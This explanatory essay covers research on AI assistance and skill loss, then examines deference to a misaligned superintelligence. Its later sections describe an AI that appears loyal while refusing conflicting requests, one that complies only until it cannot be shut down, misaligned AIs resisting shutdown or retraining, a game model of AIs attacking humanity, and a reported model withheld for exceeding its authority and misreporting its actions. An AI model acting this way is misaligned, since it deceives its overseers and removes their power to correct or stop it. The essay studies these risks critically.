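Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a set of tools for the programming language Python that none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could ask an AI assistant able to write the complete solution, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

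The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who had not, a moderate to large difference (Cohen's d = 0.738, p = 0.010). That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the study, the averages were 50% with AI and 67% without. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

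The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, those who asked for explanations may simply have been more interested in learning. All the programmers were told to work as fast as they could and were paid a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

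Larger experiments have found similar effects in other subject areas. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of problems, with or without an AI that would supply the answers. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

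In the first experiment, which used fractions, people who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had never had it solved 74%. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. After exclusions, the group without AI had lost 26% of its members and the group with AI only 3%.

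The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The effect was smaller, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 585 participants did as follows on the final problems:

| Group | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had AI (everyone) | 71% | 10% |
| Had AI and mainly asked it for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had AI and asked it for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
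| Had AI but said they did not use it | 89% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had the AI, while people who asked for answers did worse. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were just worse at fractions, but they may have been less willing to make an effort. The effect also appeared in a third experiment, which tested reading comprehension in 168 people. Those who had lost the AI solved 76% of the problems, against 89% for those who never had it.

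This isn't good evidence that using AI made anyone worse than before. The people without AI had just practised on a series of similar problems, while many of those with AI had copied the answers. Some of the AI users may also have given up because they were annoyed to lose it. The researchers tested them straight away, so we don't know whether they would have been more persistent the next day.

Easier access to help may make the problem worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the AI was taken away. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. The harm was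 smaller when the AI tutored students by guiding them through the problems.

Most of these experiments used a chat assistant, but many programmers now use agents that do much more of the work on their own. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, because people can use them with even less thought. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding.

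None of the experiments shows what happens over years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website between 2018 and 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to elite competitions. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to get more out of their practice, while the others used it to avoid practising. But the study is observational, and people who were already losing interest may have been more likely to let an AI do the work.

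### Losing a skill one already has

The programmers and students failed to learn something new. Losing a skill after years of practice could be different, and the best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced.

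The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 points.

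Trials have found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 points while doctors use it. So patients could be better off overall even if doctors lose some skill, and a clinic that always left the AI on might never notice the loss.

The drop may have other causes. Men and older people are more likely to have adenomas, and the later patients included more men but were slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. The doctors' workload was harder to adjust for. They did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so they may have been more tired or rushed. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused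 the drop.

Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. Someone who is used to seeing polyps marked on a screen may look less carefully when the marks aren't there, and might recover after a few weeks without them. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after as before (0.063 and 0.062), so they may mainly have missed less serious ones.

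A longer study found no such decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes how Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, using more than 4,700 colonoscopies from matched patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better after the AI was introduced, even when they worked without it. Weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The study isn't conclusive, because it covered a single centre and its researchers included developers of the AI system. But it shows that long use of AI need not make experienced doctors worse, and that some may learn from seeing what the AI marks.

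### When dependence makes people more independent

In some relationships, people who can depend on someone become less dependent. The psychologist Brooke Feeney tested this with couples in *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007). She measured how much people accepted their partner's need for support, for example by responding sensitively when the partner was distressed. In two studies, people whose partners were more accepting tended to function more independently. Feeney used couples' own reports, but also watched them in the laboratory and varied the help that partners gave.

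One explanation is that people take more risks when they can count on support if something goes wrong. A woman may be more willing to start a business if she knows her husband will be kind to her if it fails. But independence could also lead to acceptance, because it is easier to be patient with someone who rarely needs help. In *Social support is a balancing act*, Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues (2022) build on Feeney's idea and argue that partners can reduce each other's anxiety about the relationship by supporting both dependence and independence.

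The kind of help a partner gives may explain why Feeney's results can seem to conflict with Fitzsimons and Finkel's finding that thinking about a partner's help made people try less hard. If a learner driver's husband calms her down after a bad lesson, she still has to do the driving, and she may go back to it sooner. If he drives her everywhere instead, she gets where she wants to go but doesn't practise. Similarly, a student still has something to work out if an AI gives a hint instead of the answer.

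This would also explain why Bandura's cycle doesn't appear everywhere. Relying on a proxy should do most harm when people are still learning a skill and the proxy does the part that would have taught them. It should do less harm to people who already have the skill and keep using it, like Okumura's better doctors. The nursing home residents differ from both groups, because their carers may have given them a reason not to use skills they still had. Better explanations would help the student but not the resident, who needs company that doesn't depend on her being helpless.

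Losing a skill is not always bad, since a shopkeeper who hires a bookkeeper can get better at something else. But she may still need to know enough to tell whether he is making mistakes. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI fell furthest behind those who had none on this kind of skill. A programmer who lets an AI write all her code may therefore come to rely on it more while becoming less able to notice when it is wrong.

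## Whether deferring to a superintelligence with other goals could be proxy control

Suppose a superintelligence runs most of the world's farms, hospitals and power stations, and people leave the big decisions to it. They are healthy and comfortable, but the AI's main goal is to build ever larger computers and run calculations that mean nothing to anybody else. AI researchers would call it misaligned, because its goals differ from what people want. Whether these people have proxy control depends largely on what happens when they want something that would interfere with the AI's goal.

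### Three tests and four AIs

Bandura would ask whether people's requests change what the AI does. Sen would ask whether outcomes would still follow people's wants if those wants changed, and Pettit whether people could check the AI and overrule or replace it. An AI can pass one of these tests and fail another:

| AI | Do requests change outcomes? | Do outcomes follow people's wants? | Can people check or replace it? |
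|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions and accepts correction | Yes | Yes, if people ask for what they want | Yes |
| Kind, but nobody can check it | Perhaps, though people may not need to ask | Yes | No |
| Has other goals but provides for people | Mostly when granting them costs it nothing | Mostly when their wants don't conflict with its goals | No |
| The same AI, when people believe it serves them | As above | As above | No, and they see no need to |

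The obedient AI is like the tenant's lawyer, and relying on it is proxy control on anyone's definition. It could still produce bad results, because people ask for foolish things and one person's instructions may harm somebody else. People can also correct it only if they know what it has done, and existing AI systems sometimes fail to tell them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to perform and did not always accurately disclose its actions (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI could still hold the model back, and people would need that kind of power over a superintelligence.

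The kind AI is like the attentive guardian, but on a much larger scale. It gives people a lot of effective freedom in Sen's sense, but it dominates them in Pettit's sense, as both Sparrow and Luck accept.

People who live under the AI with other goals may be just as comfortable, but for a different reason. A dairy farmer calls the vet when a cow is ill because sick cows give less milk. The cow gets good care, but the farmer isn't acting as her proxy, and the care will stop when she no longer produces enough milk. An AI might look after people because they are useful to it or because doing so takes almost none of its resources. Either way, the benefit to people is only a side effect, so this isn't proxy control even in the broad sense.

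In the last case, only people's beliefs are different. They have more perceived control than people who know about the AI's other goals, but just as little actual control.

### A record that looks loyal

People might expect to notice such an AI from its record of refusing requests. An example with invented numbers shows why they might not.

Suppose people make 1,000 requests of the AI. Of these, 900 don't conflict with its goals, such as a request for a cure for gout, and it grants 95% of them. The other 100 do conflict, perhaps because people want land or electricity that the AI could use for its computers, and it grants 5% of those.

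| Kind of request | Requests | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the AI nothing | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| Conflicts with its goals | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

An AI can do 86% of what people ask, which most people would be pleased with from a builder, and still give them no influence over the matters on which they and it disagree. Suppose 90% of requests don't conflict with the AI's goals and it grants 95% of those, but it grants only 5% of the requests that do conflict. Suppose also that people who don't ask for something get it anyway 20% of the time when there is no conflict and 5% of the time when there is. Asking then raises the chance of getting it by 0.75 (0.95 − 0.20) when there is no conflict and by 0 (0.05 − 0.05) when there is. The average over all requests is 0.675 (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0), which is higher than the lawyer's 0.6.

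The conflicting requests may also be the most important ones. If each matters ten times as much to people as a harmless one, the AI satisfies only 48% of what they care about (905 ÷ 1,900).

A loyal but fallible AI could have the same overall record as this one, granting 86% of requests of every kind and failing on the rest through ordinary mistakes. If people can't tell which requests conflict with the disloyal AI's goals, the two records will look the same, however long they watch. If they can, the difference will soon show, because the disloyal AI refuses 95% of conflicting requests and the loyal one refuses 14%. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely would be about 87% sure that she had the disloyal one after it refused a single conflicting request (0.95 ÷ 1.09).

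So people would need to test the AI on requests that conflict with its goals, which they could only do if they had some idea of what those goals were. A clever AI could also grant such requests while people could still shut it down and start refusing afterwards, in which case even a record that separated these requests from the rest would mislead them.

A request to let people turn the AI off or change it would conflict with almost any goal the AI had. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a misaligned AI would have strong reasons to resist both, since either would stop it from achieving its goal. An AI that refuses requests when interests conflict will therefore probably fail Pettit's test too, unless people can stop it without its cooperation.

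### Why lawyers and God seem different

Human proxies also have goals of their own. A lawyer may care more about his fee than about his client, and a politician may care more about winning than about mending roads. We still count them as proxies, so having other goals doesn't by itself rule out proxy control.

These people can serve as proxies because others have some power over them. The lawyer loses his fee if the client dismisses him, and a court may punish him if he steals from her. The politician has to face an election. These arrangements give the lawyer and the politician reason to grant many requests they would otherwise prefer to refuse. They don't work perfectly, and a rich client often gets more from them than a poor one. But they give people some influence when interests conflict, which people don't have over the AI in the example.

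The arrangements also assume that whoever enforces them can understand and restrain the proxy. A judge can follow a lawyer's argument, and the police can arrest a lawyer who breaks the law. A superintelligence might be able to mislead the judge or disable the police. People could ask other AIs to judge it, but then they would need a way to know whether those AIs were on their side.

Religious people rely on God as a proxy they can't dismiss or take to court, and whose purposes many of them say they can't understand. A mother whose son dies despite her prayers may still trust that God had a reason, but she generally takes that reason to include her son's good or her own. If a superintelligence let him die so that it could use the hospital's electricity, it would have no such reason. Her grounds for deferring to God's unknown purposes would not apply to an AI whose purposes were known to leave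 her out.

If the mother is wrong about God, her position is like that of people who wrongly believe that the AI serves them. They could easily explain away its refusals by telling themselves that something so much cleverer must know best. If depending on an authority makes people trust it more, as some of van der Toorn's experiments suggest, they would find this explanation especially tempting.

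### Bargaining with an AI

People would have more influence over the AI if it wanted something from them. Salib and Goldstein think the law should let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often pursue goals other people don't share. The proposal is for AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people, so it may not apply to a superintelligence.

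They argue that under present law, people and misaligned AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI's owner can shut it down or reprogram it whenever a better one becomes available, so the AI has reason to attack first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if they attack each other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

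The two sides can't solve this by signing a treaty. If an AI broke a contract not to overthrow humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, people might give an AI some computing power to use as it likes, in return for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking. The choices then look like this:

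| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If trade lasts, it can give people real proxy control. Someone with computing power to offer can ask for the vaccine and will probably get it, and she can sue if she doesn't. The AI doesn't have to care about her, just as a mechanic doesn't have to care about the people whose cars he repairs.

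Trade may not last, though. Attacking is still the best reply to an attack (1,000 instead of 0), so each side has to be fairly confident that the other will keep trading. There is some evidence that trade itself makes people more peaceful. In a randomised trial that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Israelis and Palestinians have similar abilities and needs, so the result may not apply to people and AIs.

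The model also assumes that both sides care about distant gains as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that if the sides cared less about distant gains, it would generally take more exchanges for trade to become the better choice. But if each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, the total value of trade could never exceed 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking would be worth more. The same is true if there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will break down for good. Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are only illustrative, so the model shows that peace through trade is possible but not how likely it is.

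A superintelligence might also have little to gain from trading with people. People now own all the computers, but an AI that could build its own wouldn't need to buy time on theirs. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could keep selling their labour even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can check 1,000 translations an hour and a person can check five. If the AI has something more valuable to do, it gains by paying a person to check five translations, which saves it 18 seconds of work.

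But the AI would pay at most what those 18 seconds are worth to it. If its time is extremely valuable, that could be a good hourly wage. If AIs have also bid up the price of land and energy, that wage might not be enough to buy lunch. Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from a trade, but what people gain may not be enough to live on. It also gives the AI no reason to trade for something it could take.

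### Sharing the AI's aims, or just feeling in control

People could remove the conflict by coming to want what the AI wants, which would be vicarious control. For example, a woman might decide that the AI's vast calculations are the greatest thing humanity has ever had a part in, and feel proud of every new computer.

Changing her wants to match what happens wouldn't give her any influence. If she went back to wanting a forest where the AI had built a computer, she still wouldn't get the forest. She is like Pettit's prisoner who learns to prefer prison. It would be worse if the AI had caused the change, because her wants would then follow its goals.

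People might also share the AI's aim without giving up any of their own. If someone had always wanted to know the answers to the AI's calculations, the AI would be getting her what she wanted, much as a scientist benefits from a rival's discovery. That would be good luck, and it would last only while their interests coincided.

Perhaps feeling in control would be enough. People who believed that the AI served them might worry less than people who knew it didn't, much as the button in Glass and Singer's noise experiment helped people who never pressed it. But people who trust a misaligned AI may some day test their control by asking for something that conflicts with its goals. If it refuses, they might be more distressed than if they had never trusted it, a risk that the studies of people with AIDS and severe arthritis also suggested.

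A comforting belief that the AI serves them also does more harm while people can still correct or replace the AI, because if the belief is false, it may stop them from acting in time. Once they have permanently lost that power, the belief does less harm, and there is a better case for not telling them the truth. Even then, the belief would improve their mood without giving them any more say in what happens to them.

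### Whether the AI would go on providing

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI keeps people fed and healthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it almost certainly wouldn't do so. One of their central points, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*, is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI that kept people only because they were useful would sooner or later find something better.

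It might still keep them if it cared about them slightly, since a superintelligence could support humanity on a tiny share of its resources. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. Its good behaviour may depend on its present circumstances, and it will have many more options once it is powerful. In the example above, the AI granted 86% of requests because only a tenth conflicted with its goals. If it found uses for more of the world's land and energy, and half of all requests then conflicted with its goals, it would grant only 50% without having changed.

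Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could care slightly about people in many ways, most of them bad. Suppose it had a weak preference for free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, in which case humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, as human conservationists might remove agonising parasites from nature if they could. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

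A proxy that grants every wish could still lead to disaster, and until then it would perfectly pass the test of responding to requests. This is a good reason not to rely on that test alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle care about people in the right way, and that people might one day build an AI that does what they mean. They think it matters more that an AI lets people correct it when they realise they have made a mistake, but they expect this to be hard to preserve as AIs become more capable. They see no realistic way to achieve either with present methods, in which developers train AIs they don't understand.

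A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven. It says the risk of extinction depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle: how hard it is to give AIs the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

The question about goals matters most here. The list of bad ways to care shows that good ways are a small part of what is possible, but the chance of getting a good one depends on how well developers can aim for it. They do try, by training AIs to be helpful and discarding many that aren't. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this training shapes how an AI behaves in training much more than what it would do with great power. If they are right, an AI with other goals would probably provide for people only for a time. If they are wrong, developers might build an AI that really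 does act for people, which wouldn't be the AI in this example.

### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control to AIs that all did as they were told. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to work in them. For more than a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops stock what people want because people have wages to spend.

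If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose to those that don't. Workers will then lose their wages, and strikes will no longer cost their employers much. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. Because none of this requires an AI to rebel or deceive anyone, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI follow its designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent it.

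The obedient AI may pass all three tests for the company that owns it while weakening everyone else's influence over that company and over the government. A delivery driver who loses her job to such an AI can't instruct it, and her vote may count for less if her government no longer depends on people like her.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer through welfare payments or shares, while AIs make more and more of the economic decisions. Most of the economy might eventually go towards calculations that no human understands or cares about. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food and housing because AIs outbid them for land and energy. People living in relative disempowerment could easily mistake it for successful proxy control, since the economy would look like it was thriving. It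 could also turn into absolute disempowerment as AIs found more uses for scarce resources.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to notice and stop this, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth and make them harder to stop.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That isn't a safe assumption, because millions of people who had lost their incomes would have strong reasons to demand a halt, and at first they would still have votes. Rai notes that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026. But it is much harder to keep to a slowdown while competitors carry on than to call for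 one.

Institutions may also serve people whose work they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies try hard to please them. This suggests that votes can protect people who don't work, but it doesn't show that votes would protect everyone if nobody worked, because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves.

### How people defer to AI now

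There is no superintelligence to defer to yet, but many people already ask AI assistants how to run their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers didn't treat deference itself as harmful. A patient who relies on her doctor gives him power over her treatment and her understanding of her illness, but she loses out only if he fails to do what she considers to be in her best interests. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They called this disempowerment potential. In an example from Anthropic's account of the study, a user fears she has a rare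 disease because of some common symptoms. The potential for false beliefs was severe if Claude confirmed her diagnosis without caveats, but there was none if it explained that many conditions share those symptoms and suggested seeing a doctor.

Severe cases were rare:

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
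| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

Even so, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). So people were most at risk when they asked for help with personal matters, where answers are also hardest to check.

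Some users gave Claude an authority that few would give a lawyer, calling it "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and telling it that it knew better than they did. The Decoder reports that severe cases of this kind occur in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Other users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

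Users' ratings were a poor guide to these problems. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it. But it was above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users who hadn't noticed the harm were pleased, like people who believe that a misaligned AI serves them.

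This matters for AI training because companies often use people's ratings to decide which answers to reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers, using 360 invented conversations designed to encourage an AI to take over. Choosing the answers that this model scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

The ratings have other possible explanations. People chose which conversations to rate, and they rated whole conversations, so nobody knows how they would have liked a different answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have a strong desire to defer. If so, a high rating could mean that users got the help they wanted, though not necessarily help that was good for them. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice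 but had no lasting improvement in wellbeing.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could mean that people were handing over more of their decisions, that they had become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or that different people were leaving ratings.

The study covers only one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately. It would miss a user who took bad advice and never came back to say so, and it can't show whether someone came to rely on Claude more over several months. The researchers also used Claude models to classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but "mild" and "moderate" are only one level apart, so the rates are rough.

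Outsiders can't easily check them, because Anthropic holds the data. The company acknowledges that outside researchers must use either analyses that answer the labs' own questions or public datasets that may not reflect how most people use AI. In spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design their own studies of how people use Claude and run them through its analysis tool.
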